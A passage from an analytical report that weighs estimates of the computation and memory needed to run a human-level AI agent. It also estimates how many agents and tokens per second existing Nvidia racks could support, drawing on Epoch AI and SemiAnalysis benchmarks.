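| Izhikevich's simplified neuron | 13 per millisecond | 1.3 × 10^15 | 0.7 |
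| Hodgkin-Huxley equations | 120 per 0.1 millisecond | 1.2 × 10^17 | 60 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 20 million per millisecond | 2 × 10^21 | 1,000,000 |

The classic Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe the electric currents flowing through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith's best guess is that matching a human brain would take less computation than running these equations for every neuron. A number of the experts he interviewed expected a simpler model to be enough, and he thinks many computational neuroscientists who have a view would agree.

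The last row comes from the strongest evidence he found for a very high figure. Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks in 2020 to imitate a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex. The networks had to predict the neuron's spikes to the millisecond, given random inputs at 1,278 synapses. A network with seven layers of 128 channels did this very accurately. It needs about 10 million multiplications a millisecond, each followed by an addition, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for a single neuron. If every neuron in the brain needed as much, running one human-level agent would take about a million H100-equivalents.

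Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, whose effect on the neuron depends on the voltage already present. Without its contribution, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could approximate the neuron's behavior.

Carlsmith takes the result seriously but doesn't treat it as strong evidence. It came from a single study, unpublished at the time, and the researchers thought a smaller network might work. Predicting every spike to the millisecond may also demand far more precision than thinking requires. And a system can be hard to predict without doing much useful computation. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to predict but couldn't be used as one. The researchers proposed a direct test in which they would teach a living neuron of this type a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be powerful evidence for the high figure, but Paul Christiano,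 then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

Much of the dispute is about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. Groups of synapses on one branch can interact before their combined effect reaches the cell body. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the branching shape limits how much computation this can add. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and a threshold takes 10 FLOP, adding the inputs and applying one threshold takes about 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own threshold, and adding the results at the cell body brings the total to 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

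This is a good argument against the highest figures, but it assumes that the program already does one operation per input at every time step. In a program that computes only when signals arrive, a neuron with 1,000 synapses might receive one signal a millisecond. Recomputing 100 branches every millisecond would then take hundreds of times more computation than processing the signals. Simpler models of dendrites use far fewer branches, and a program might not have to update them so often. Carlsmith still considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in this part of the estimate.

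Small nervous systems offer some evidence that fine detail often doesn't matter. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles. When researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, very different settings produced nearly the same rhythm. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, warns that most such models still cannot switch smoothly between rhythms as the animal does. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a more discouraging case. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Computing power does not seem to have been the main obstacle, so the failure mostly reflects how little anyone understood about what the neurons do.

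### The case for 10^14 or less

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count and concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit for matching a human brain. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card in 2023, can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a PC with one of these cards could run a human-level agent at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

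He first changes the number of synapses, because he thinks 10^14 is a much better guess than 10^15. He traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounds several numbers up. That calculation also treats every neuron like a pyramidal cell of the cortex, which has thousands of synapses. AI Impacts' estimate of 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14 mostly supports his guess. He also prefers 0.1 signals a second per synapse to 1. This gives a total of 10^13 signals a second, and he allows for up to 10^14.

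Byrnes also budgets one FLOP per signal, where Carlsmith allows up to 100. He points to a theory of the cortex in which synapses work in small clusters. In a simplified version, a branch of the neuron responds if all ten synapses in any one cluster receive signals together. A computer could check this with the logical operations AND and OR, which are simpler than arithmetic. He suspects that real neurons do other things as well. The computer engineer who counted updates at every time step objected that each synapse in effect performs a multiplication and an addition, because its strength varies.

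Byrnes's third argument is that running an algorithm takes far less computation than simulating the tissue that runs it. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles. If it instead simulated every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, it would take orders of magnitude longer. Byrnes thinks a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could likewise write it directly for a chip. He thinks the cerebellum, for example, is mostly a workaround for slow biological signals, and a chip would not need one.

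For this, Byrnes lowers his estimate by another factor of "maybe" 100 and says he is "stating this without justification". Another researcher later asked him why 10^14 might be a better estimate than 10^15, and he replied that he did not want to say more in public than he had already written.

The missing justification matters less because fewer synapses and one FLOP per signal already bring the total to between 10^13 and 10^14, which makes the factor of 100 a safety margin. If each signal really took 100 FLOP, the margin would exactly cancel the error. But the two steps rest on much the same belief, that a neuron's contribution is far simpler than its biology. If the complexity Beniaguev and colleagues found matters for thinking, the estimate of one FLOP per signal and the margin are probably both wrong.

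The examples also support a smaller saving than Byrnes takes. In a later update, he adds the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate the console perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times faster. Rougher imitations ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Giving up perfection therefore saved a factor of about 100, as Byrnes supposes, but the rougher program still needed a clock about eight times faster than the original machine's. Carlsmith's low figure of one FLOP per signal is already based on a rough imitation, since it ignores nearly everything inside the cell. The analogy is therefore a strong reason to doubt estimates of 10^17 and above that come from simulating neurons in detail, but a weaker reason to go below 10^14.

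Some people still give much lower estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got one running on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim. One critic replied that a 286 couldn't even process live video at a few operations per pixel per frame.

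### Arguments for a higher figure

Nathan Helm-Burger spent a few months on the same question and carefully compared his conclusions with Carlsmith's. Using different sources and reasoning, he also arrived at about 10^15 FLOP/s, perhaps slightly more but below 5 × 10^15. He concluded that slow processes, such as changes in which genes a cell uses, hardly affect the total because they happen rarely. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though both estimates depend on the same uncertain neuroscience.

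David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad and was one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, accepts 10^14 synapses but allows about 1,000 FLOP a second for each, which makes 10^17 in total. He allows this much to account for learning. He thinks that each small compartment of a neuron behaves like a system of about ten interacting variables, changing around 100 times a second, and that this helps determine how synapses strengthen or weaken. His estimate for thinking without learning would be a lot lower. If he is right, an agent that learns as a brain does would need about 50 H100-equivalents, and one that doesn't learn would need far fewer. By contrast, Byrnes guesses that fewer than 1% of signals at synapses have anything to do with learning, because the cortex changes itself only when something surprises or confuses it.

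Estimates for copying a particular brain are higher still. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom held a workshop on the subject in 2007 and later estimated the computation required at 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for the three levels of detail that participants found most plausible, according to AI Impacts. The participants wanted to reproduce a brain's workings, in some cases down to its chemistry. An agent that only has to do a person's work can leave out most of that detail, so these figures are a poor guide to what it would need.

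Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also gave a much higher figure than Carlsmith's. By January 2023, 108 people had estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would use five years after its first demonstration. Their median was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 150 H100-equivalents. If the chips in the reference stock ran at their full specified speed, they could run about 100,000 such agents, compared with about 32 million at Carlsmith's figure.

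Byrnes thinks the Metaculus median is at least 3,000 times too high. He found only one specific argument for such numbers in the question's comments. Anthony Aguirre, who made it, expected evolution to have brought neurons within a factor of a hundred or so of the Landauer limit. Byrnes replies that a nerve fibre spends a great deal of energy carrying spikes from one place to another, which involves no computation. Carlsmith's figures support Byrnes, because a typical spike in the cortex uses so much energy that, if neurons ran near the limit, it would have to represent millions of FLOP of unavoidable work.

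The forecasters' median of 3 × 10^17 may be high because they were predicting how much hardware a real AI system would use, and a real system could be very inefficient. The Metaculus test is also the easier kind that Byrnes suspects an enormous language model might pass by brute force. The median could be about right for such a model without showing how many operations per second would match a brain.

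Wasteful software is also first on Byrnes's own list of ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. AI researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain an enormous amount of computation, and compensate with more hardware. If nobody found that principle within a few years, human-level agents would still need 10^17 FLOP/s or more, even if the brain does the equivalent of only 10^14.

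Comparing a language model with the brain gives a rough idea of whether artificial networks waste computation. Byrnes made this comparison with GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights. He assumed that a thought lasts 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of the cortex. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, one thought requires 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimated that a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3 together require 3 × 10^11 FLOP, which would make the model ten times more efficient than the brain. A commenter corrected the GPT-3 figure to about 8 × 10^11 FLOP and argued that the two are about equally efficient, given the uncertainty in the brain figure.

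The comparison depends on treating one pass through GPT-3 as equal to one human thought, which overrates the model. GPT-3 could not do most people's jobs, and newer models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer a hard question. If a model needed a thousand passes to reach a conclusion that a person reaches in one thought, the thousandfold margin that worries Byrnes would disappear.

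## How much memory would a brain-like agent need?

A chip that does as many operations per second as a brain could still run an agent at less than human speed, because it may spend most of its time waiting for data. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes a calculation by Jacob Cannell, who ran one of the larger GPU rental markets in 2023. A GPU of about 2022 could do up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, or one byte for every thousand operations. Ordinary processors could fetch close to one byte per operation for much of the era before GPUs.

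Manufacturers put memory and arithmetic units on separate pieces of silicon because specialised memory chips are much cheaper per byte. Data then has to travel between them, and a GPU can do many calculations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. Synapses don't have this problem because the strength of a synapse is the stored information, and it acts on each signal where the signal arrives.

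A program that kept one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would need 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s, although by Carlsmith's estimate half of one H100 could do the arithmetic. The computer engineer who counted updates at every time step similarly estimated that 48 data-centre GPUs would supply enough arithmetic for one brain but only about 5% of the 68 terabytes of memory. The engineer therefore suggested 960 GPUs, which would cost perhaps $50 million with the surrounding equipment. An AI company could easily afford that for one agent, but not for millions.

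### The case for 10 gigabytes

Byrnes thinks that estimating a brain's knowledge from its number of synapses gives far too high a figure. He originally argued that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

He got there by comparing the brain with GPT-3. Going by brain scans and the effects of brain injuries, he supposes that about a tenth of the cortex mainly holds knowledge that a language model also has, such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. GPT-3's weights take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. Byrnes guesses that engineers could squeeze them into 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that the result would still contain a hundred times more of this knowledge than any person has. That leaves 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex:

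100 GB ÷ 100 × 10 = 10 GB

As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits (about a dozen letters of plain text) every second would accumulate 10 gigabytes in 25 years. Byrnes thinks even that rate may be too high. But he also suspects that nobody could fit enough knowledge of the world into 16 megabytes, the most memory that the 286 chip in Yudkowsky's claim can address.

The rest of the cortex deals with sight, hearing, movement and much else, so it might hold far more information for its size than the language areas do. Byrnes answers that AI models already recognise speech, label images and control robots at least decently, and he believes each of those models would compress to less than a gigabyte. But performing decently is a lower standard than matching a person, so this evidence is only suggestive.

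The hundredfold gap between GPT-3 and a person is also a guess. One commenter objected that Byrnes assumed his conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already stored everything needed for human-level language. Cannell found the gap implausible because people are more capable than GPT-3. Byrnes replied that people's main advantage is in working out how to do unfamiliar things, which he attributed more to how they learn than to what they know. He conceded that some of this skill may be stored information, picked up from varied experience. If most of it is, 10 gigabytes is too low.

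Byrnes also has to explain why a brain would use a thousand synapses for every bit. His clearest example is the visual cortex, where hundreds of thousands of small columns of cells each process one patch of the scene. Each column has to learn separately how to detect an edge, while an image-recognition program learns this once and applies it everywhere. The visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, though. More generally, the value stored in a synapse can't be used in a calculation elsewhere, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. Groups of about ten neighbouring synapses may also work as a single connection, and the brain needs spare copies because neurons misfire and die.

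The engineer objected that a GPU working on every patch of an image at once would need as many copies of the edge detector. This is partly true of the small, very fast memory next to the arithmetic units, but image-recognition programs routinely store a single copy in the GPU's main memory. Chess also suggests that a computer can sometimes need far fewer stored numbers than a brain has synapses. Byrnes estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million weights can play better than any human, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses.

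### The correction to 100 gigabytes

In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to about 100. A reader had reminded him of people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The reader assumed a megabyte per book, or 9 gigabytes in total. Byrnes thinks about 3 gigabytes might be enough if Peek's brain stored references to whole words, but Peek also memorised telephone directories, which are harder to compress. The books alone could have taken up between a third and nearly all of the original limit.

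The new figure is best treated as a cautious upper limit, because nothing about Peek requires as much as 100 gigabytes. The reader also noted that Peek drew few connections between the things he had read. An agent doing ordinary professional work might need much less verbatim memory than he had.

Even so, the correction is a problem for Byrnes's claim that a gaming PC would probably be enough. He had assumed a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which would hold 10 gigabytes of knowledge with room to spare. Holding 100 gigabytes would take five RTX 4090s, which have 24 gigabytes each. The larger store would also take longer to read. An RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes 100 times a second but 100 gigabytes only 10 times, even if all of it fit in the card's memory.

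Byrnes still stands by his 75% probability, explaining in a footnote that he had already left plenty of room for error. This is reasonable as far as speed goes, because he never claimed that thinking requires reading all of memory 100 times a second. Most of a person's memory seems to be dormant at any moment. A man looking at a painting may not think of a silly drawing from his schooldays until a friend reminds him of it. If his brain had been searching everything he knew several times a second, he would have remembered it without help. An AI that worked the same way would read only a small part of its memory for each thought.

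Byrnes's answer is weaker on capacity, because a 16-gigabyte card has little room beyond 10 gigabytes. But if most memories are dormant, a PC could perhaps keep them in its ordinary memory or on a disk and load them into the graphics card when needed. The engineer suggested a similar design, in which an AI made of many specialised networks takes a moment to load the right ones when it changes task. With 100 gigabytes to store, a gaming PC looks less suitable for running a human-level agent, though it might still work.

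Byrnes admitted to a second mistake, which matters more for agents that keep learning. He had been careless about the difference between useful information and the capacity to store it. A network with 100 billion random weights, trained on a single token, has enormous capacity but contains almost no useful information. He now thinks a brain needs spare capacity to learn, because besides the beliefs it acts on, it keeps track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why developers often get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

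Compression would discard those hypotheses, and an agent that had to keep learning would need them. Byrnes replies that the agent would need them less than 1% of the time and could otherwise think with a much smaller, compressed store. That saving may not be enough for a gaming PC. If 1% of 10^14 signals a second each required one byte from the larger store, the total would be 10^12 bytes a second, the most an RTX 4090 can read. With 10^13 signals and a tenth of 1%, the total would be a hundredth of that. The larger store would also have to be kept somewhere. Byrnes expects clever researchers to find ways around such problems, and says he had already lowered his probabilities slightly because of Cannell's criticism.

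### Cannell's objections

Cannell accepts that about 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, but he doesn't think an RTX 4090 could process them. A GPU reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Neurons in the cortex connect to at most about a tenth of their possible local partners, so a table of their connections would be mostly zeros, and most of the GPU's multiplications would be by zero. Cannell counts 10^15 entries, updated 100 times a second, for a total of 10^17 operations a second. This is a thousand times Byrnes's figure and would take about 50 H100-equivalents.

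Memory speed is a separate problem. A GPU can do a thousand operations per byte only if it uses each number it fetches many times, for example by applying the same weights to many inputs at once. An agent with its own weights has one stream of thought, so the chip uses each weight only once per fetch. Cannell allows about one byte per operation, so the agent would need 10^14 bytes a second, the combined memory speed of a hundred RTX 4090s. Storing one byte per synapse would take about 4,200 of the cards.

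Byrnes replies that a program doesn't need a virtual neuron for every real one. If the brain represents an idea by a scattered set of active neurons, a programmer could give that idea a serial number. A hundred neurons that work as a unit could become one function in the code.

But Cannell argues that a more compact store takes more arithmetic to use. His example is a small neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene. A program has to run the whole network to find out what is at a single point, whereas a lookup table would take up much more space but give the answer almost immediately. Cannell thinks this trade-off is unavoidable, and that the brain does what a language model does with a larger store that is quicker to use.

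Byrnes answers that if this were right, the brain should do far more thinking per operation than GPT-3 does. His rough comparison of the two showed no such advantage, even after Cannell corrected the figure for GPT-3.

Cannell also cites brain-imaging studies in which language models predicted activity in the brain's language areas, and concludes that the models and those areas compute mostly the same thing. Byrnes asks him to imagine scientists who have never thought of reusing one edge detector across an image. They might build a much larger network that learned a separate detector for every patch, find that its features matched the visual cortex's, and wrongly conclude that the cortex worked the same way. Similar activity is therefore weak evidence about how much memory the underlying method needs.

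Cannell's argument about learning is stronger. GPT-3 trained on nearly a thousand times as much language as a person takes in, and he thinks the brain can learn from so little because its network is so large. Byrnes calls this coherent but believes it is mostly wrong. This is probably their most important disagreement for an agent that has to learn a job from a few weeks' experience, and neither offers an experiment that would settle it.

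According to Byrnes, Cannell also thinks that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs, more because of memory than arithmetic. He might have based that number on figures in his *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), which estimates that a human brain reads or writes between 10^23 and 10^25 bytes in 30 years. At the lower figure, one GPU moving 10^12 bytes a second would need about 3,000 years to move as much data, 100 GPUs would need about 30 years, and 1,000 GPUs would need about three.

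Byrnes says his estimate was for running an already trained agent. Cannell expects human-level AI to learn continuously, so that "the training run doesn't really end". If a learning agent had to match all of the brain's memory traffic, it would need about 100 GPUs for its whole working life. If only 1% of that traffic involved learning, and the rest could use a small compressed store, one or two GPUs might be enough. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell supposes, for illustration, that the best design for GPUs would need 10 of them and 10 kilowatts to rival one human brain.

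Neither of them considers electricity the main obstacle for early human-level agents. Byrnes calculates that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour to run, well below his local minimum wage.

### How many agents would fit in memory?

Nvidia's Blackwell racks had about 800,000 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total by the end of 2025. If the agents share no memory, the number that fit is this total divided by the memory each one needs.

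| Memory per agent | Basis | Agents that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | Byrnes's original limit | 80 million |
| 100 GB | Byrnes's limit since June 2024 | 8 million |
| 100 TB | One byte for each synapse | 8,000 |

The whole reference stock probably has about twice as much memory, which would double each count.

An estimate of 80 million agents that keep learning looks too optimistic, because 10 gigabytes per agent leaves no room for the spare capacity that Byrnes now thinks learning requires. The estimate of 8,000 is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that programmers would have to copy the brain synapse by synapse. If each agent needed one terabyte, ten times Byrnes's revised limit, the chips could hold 800,000 agents.

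Agents also need short-term memory. Byrnes mentions recording how long ago each of the roughly 20 billion neurons in the neocortex last fired, and expects this to take comparatively little space. But even one byte per neuron comes to 20 gigabytes, twice his original limit for everything a person knows. Adding that to a 10-gigabyte store would cut the population from 80 million to about 27 million. A program that didn't imitate individual neurons might avoid most of this extra memory.

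Whether memory or computing power limits the number of agents depends on which estimates are right. The racks have the computing power of about 8 million H100s. If the chips ran at full speed, that would be enough for 16 million agents at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second each. Computing power would then limit the number of 10-gigabyte agents, while memory would limit the number of 100-gigabyte agents. At Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 operations a second, the same chips would have enough computing power for 160 million agents, so memory would be the limit in every row of the table.

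Memory speed also limits the number of agents. At Cannell's ratio of a thousand operations per byte, the racks could read about 1.6 × 10^19 bytes a second, or their entire contents about 20 times a second. Cannell puts the speed of human thought at about 10 tokens a second, so that would be enough if each token required one or two full readings. But if every agent needed to read 10^14 bytes a second, as he calculated for a model with the brain's synapses, the racks could run only about 160,000 agents, even if each one's knowledge took up very little space.

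These counts would rise if agents could share memory. Copies of one trained system would start with the same knowledge, and many more of them might fit if each had to store only what it had learned since.

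## How many tokens per second can existing chips produce?

One copy of a language model's weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, and sharing memory this way would let more agents fit on the same chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Nvidia's newest racks could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a trillion-weight model. The total depends mainly on how much text the model processes for each answer.

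Epoch AI assumes that all 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model contains many small networks called experts and sends each token through a few of them, so it uses only 32 billion of its weights per token. Epoch AI considers requests with 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input, each followed by 1,000 tokens of output. Each user must receive at least 35 tokens (about 26 words) a second, roughly the slowest speed people find acceptable.

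### Reading the input and writing the output

A language model processes its input all at once, in a stage called prefill. The chips fetch the weights from memory and apply them to thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic limits the speed. For each token, the model also computes numbers called keys and values, which it stores in the KV cache and uses to process later tokens. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again for every new token. Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens.

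The model generates its output one token at a time, a process called decode, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chips have to read the weights and the whole KV cache again. A GB200 rack can read 576 terabytes a second at its rated speed, so reading the 500 gigabytes of weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

Generating one token for a single request uses only the 32 billion active weights, which take up 16 gigabytes. The arithmetic for those weights is only about 64 billion operations, and the rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. Fetching the weights from memory takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so a rack that served one user would leave its processors idle nearly all the time.

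Batching uses the idle time. The rack serves many requests together, and each pass through the weights produces the next token for all of them. The requests generally can't share their KV caches, because each has its own text.

### One rack, step by step

Epoch AI calculates how long a GB200 rack would take to finish a batch of B requests, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per request for the input and 0.5 for the output. Reading the weights from memory a thousand times takes 869 milliseconds, and reading the KV cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds per request.

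Operators can overlap the two kinds of work. While the chips wait for memory to write one batch of answers, they start reading the input of the next. Engineers call this chunked prefill. The slower of the two then sets the pace:

time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

output per second = 1,000 × B ÷ time per batch

The table applies these formulas to batches of different sizes.

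| Requests at once | Arithmetic (seconds) | Memory (seconds) | Rack's output (tokens per second) | Each request's speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.87 | 11,000 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 667,000 | 130 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 | 10.4 | 667,000 | 35 |

Up to about 870 requests, the rack gains a lot of output from each one it adds, at little cost in speed to the others. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are busy all the time. Extra requests then slow everyone down without raising the total. (The formulas are slightly too pessimistic for small batches, which don't need all of the experts.)

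The ceiling is far lower than a simple count of operations would suggest. At two operations per active weight, a rack could process about 11 million tokens a second. But each token of output comes with eight of input, which cuts the output to 1.25 million. The model also has to compare each token with the earlier ones, an operation called attention:

attention FLOP per token = 2 × (dₖ + dᵥ) × tokens of context × heads × layers

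Here dₖ and dᵥ are the lengths of the stored key and value for one earlier token. Each layer of the model repeats the comparison in several "heads". Attention lowers the ceiling to about 670,000 tokens a second.

Another common technique, speculative decoding, uses a small draft model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, and each correct guess saves one read of the weights from memory. This triples decode speed for a given batch but doesn't speed up prefill, so the overall gain is 1.6-fold to twofold. It helps only while memory is the bottleneck, so a rack reaches its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests, but that maximum doesn't increase.

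With all this included, Epoch AI gets 610,000 tokens a second per rack in one passage and 640,000 in another. It then adjusts for the inefficiency of real machines, using 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version with the same architecture. In the best fit, chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30% also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to each other. After the adjustment, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second, less than 4% of the figure from the simple count of operations.

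Multiplying by the number of racks, and allowing for the faster GB300s, gives the world totals.

| Input per request | Output of all GB200 and GB300 racks (tokens per second) | Average per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 417,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 125,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10,400 |

Shared equally among everyone alive, that would be between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month each.

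### Do real racks produce this much?

The figure for short inputs looks too high. The 111 runs came from InferenceX, a benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. For the Kimi K2 family on a GB200 rack system, SemiAnalysis lists 8,980 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 64 a second. That number seems to include input tokens. At 64 tokens a second each, the roughly 1,203 simultaneous requests in the test would produce 77,000 output tokens a second, while 72 chips at 8,980 would process 647,000 tokens a second. If eight of every nine tokens are input, a rack produces about 72,000 output tokens a second.

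SemiAnalysis publishes different figures for GB200 throughput at 50 tokens a second per user. *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, with results up to August 2026, gives 4,594 tokens a second per chip, while *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X* gives 13,143. On the same reading, a rack would produce between 37,000 and 105,000 output tokens a second, and all 48,000 racks would produce 2 to 5 billion instead of 20 billion.

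Part of the gap comes from the speed requirement, since a rack could handle more requests if it served each user at only 35 tokens a second. Epoch AI notes that, before the adjustment, its theoretical model overestimated the output of the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average, though by less for the runs with the highest output. The largest of those runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the 400,000 is an extrapolation. Well-tuned software might reach it, but no one has shown a rack producing that much with this model.

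For inputs of medium length, the evidence is more favourable. The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), that replays recorded sessions of AI agents fixing real software. It adds agents until the system can no longer serve them fast enough. The inputs average about 27,000 tokens. Nvidia reports a result of 57.5 agents per GB300 chip with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model of 1.6 trillion weights, when at least three quarters of requests get 30 tokens a second or more. (Artificial Analysis's launch article puts this speed target at 20.)

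A rack of 72 chips would then run about 4,140 agents. If they all wrote continuously at 30 tokens a second, they would produce 124,000 tokens a second, almost exactly the average per rack for 25,000-token inputs. The close match is partly luck, because the models differ and the agents spend some of their time waiting for tools, which lowers their output. The agents also reuse most of what they have already read, which reduces the rack's work.

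A long-context test by LMSYS, a group that develops software for running language models, gives a rough check on the lowest figure. A GB300 chip running a DeepSeek model peaked at 226 tokens a second, 1.53 times as many as a GB200, according to Wccftech. If all 3.4 million chips did as well, they would produce about 620 million tokens a second, close to the estimate of 500 million.

### Why long context costs so much

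Lengthening the input 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, cuts the output 40-fold. The arithmetic for the weights grows 16-fold, in proportion to the number of tokens. The arithmetic for attention grows about 256-fold, because there are 16 times as many tokens and each is compared with 16 times as many others. The KV cache also grows to about 4.5 gigabytes, and the chips must read all of it for each token they generate.

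Agents need long context because their working memory is mostly text. A coding agent opens a file, runs a test, reads the error and tries again, and each step adds to the record it consults at the next one. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) published a benchmark based on such sessions, which they recorded from colleagues at SemiAnalysis. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. About 44% of the sessions started helper agents, which typically worked for a couple of minutes on a narrower task.

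On these figures, the 128,000-token case is the relevant one for agents, but it is too pessimistic because Epoch AI assumes the model reads the full input from scratch for every request. A working agent sends nearly the same text at each step, with a little added at the end, and the rack can keep the KV cache from the previous step. Quilici and colleagues say agents can reuse over 95% of their input this way. That leaves roughly 7,000 new tokens to read for every 444 written, or 16 to 1 instead of 128 to 1.

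The limit then shifts towards memory speed. At 142,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 5 gigabytes. A rack that reached 30% of its rated memory speed could read a cache of that size about 35,000 times a second, generating one token each time. At that rate, all the racks together would generate about 1.7 billion tokens a second, more than three times the published figure. Processing new input would lower this rough estimate, and speculative decoding would raise it.

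The saving depends on keeping the cache while the agent waits for a tool. In the recorded sessions, the median wait was 3.84 seconds, and only about a tenth of waits lasted more than a minute. If the high-bandwidth memory fills up, operators can move caches to the server's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower. In one test with AMD software, fetching a 32,000-token cache from ordinary memory took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took 2.5 seconds.

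Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300 chips, serving 384 agents at once, and found 91% of the reusable text still in high-bandwidth memory. On eight B200s, which have two thirds as much memory, they served 196 agents and found only 73% there. The B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of cache and the B200s for 22 million. The B300s have 50% more memory but nearly twice the room for cache, because the weights take up the same space on both systems and all the extra memory goes to the cache.

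### More agents, or faster ones

The same rack can run a few agents quickly or many slowly, up to the number whose caches fill its memory. The table shows how many requests an average rack could serve at each input length, based on the world totals above and an average of 16.6 terabytes of memory per rack, of which the weights take half a terabyte.

| Input per request | Requests at 35 tokens per second each | Requests that fit in memory | Speed of each with memory full (tokens per second) |
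|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 11,900 | 54,000 | 8 |
| 25,000 tokens | 3,600 | 18,000 | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 300 | 3,600 | 3 |

With the longest inputs, a full rack could hold 12 times as many requests as it could serve at 35 tokens a second each. At that load, each request would run at only 3 tokens a second, which is about as fast as a person speaks but not necessarily fast enough to work at a person's pace.

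An agent that spends half its time waiting for tools also leaves its share of the arithmetic free for others, as long as there is room for its cache. But packing in more agents can delay answers in a way that simpler tests miss. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* explains that more sessions mean more helper agents, each starting with a fresh text that the rack hasn't processed before. These helpers tend to arrive in bursts, so agents may wait much longer for the first token of an answer, even if the rest come at the usual speed.

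Generating tokens faster costs more per token. Some AI companies sell a "fast mode" at a higher price, and *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) explains that it needs no special hardware. The operator runs smaller batches, which spreads the same hourly cost over fewer tokens. In the SemiAnalysis measurements of Kimi on GB200 chips, the cost per token rises steeply with speed.

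| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Tokens per second per chip, including input | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8,980 | $0.06 |
| 103 | 1,545 | $0.33 |
| 141 | 733 | $0.70 |

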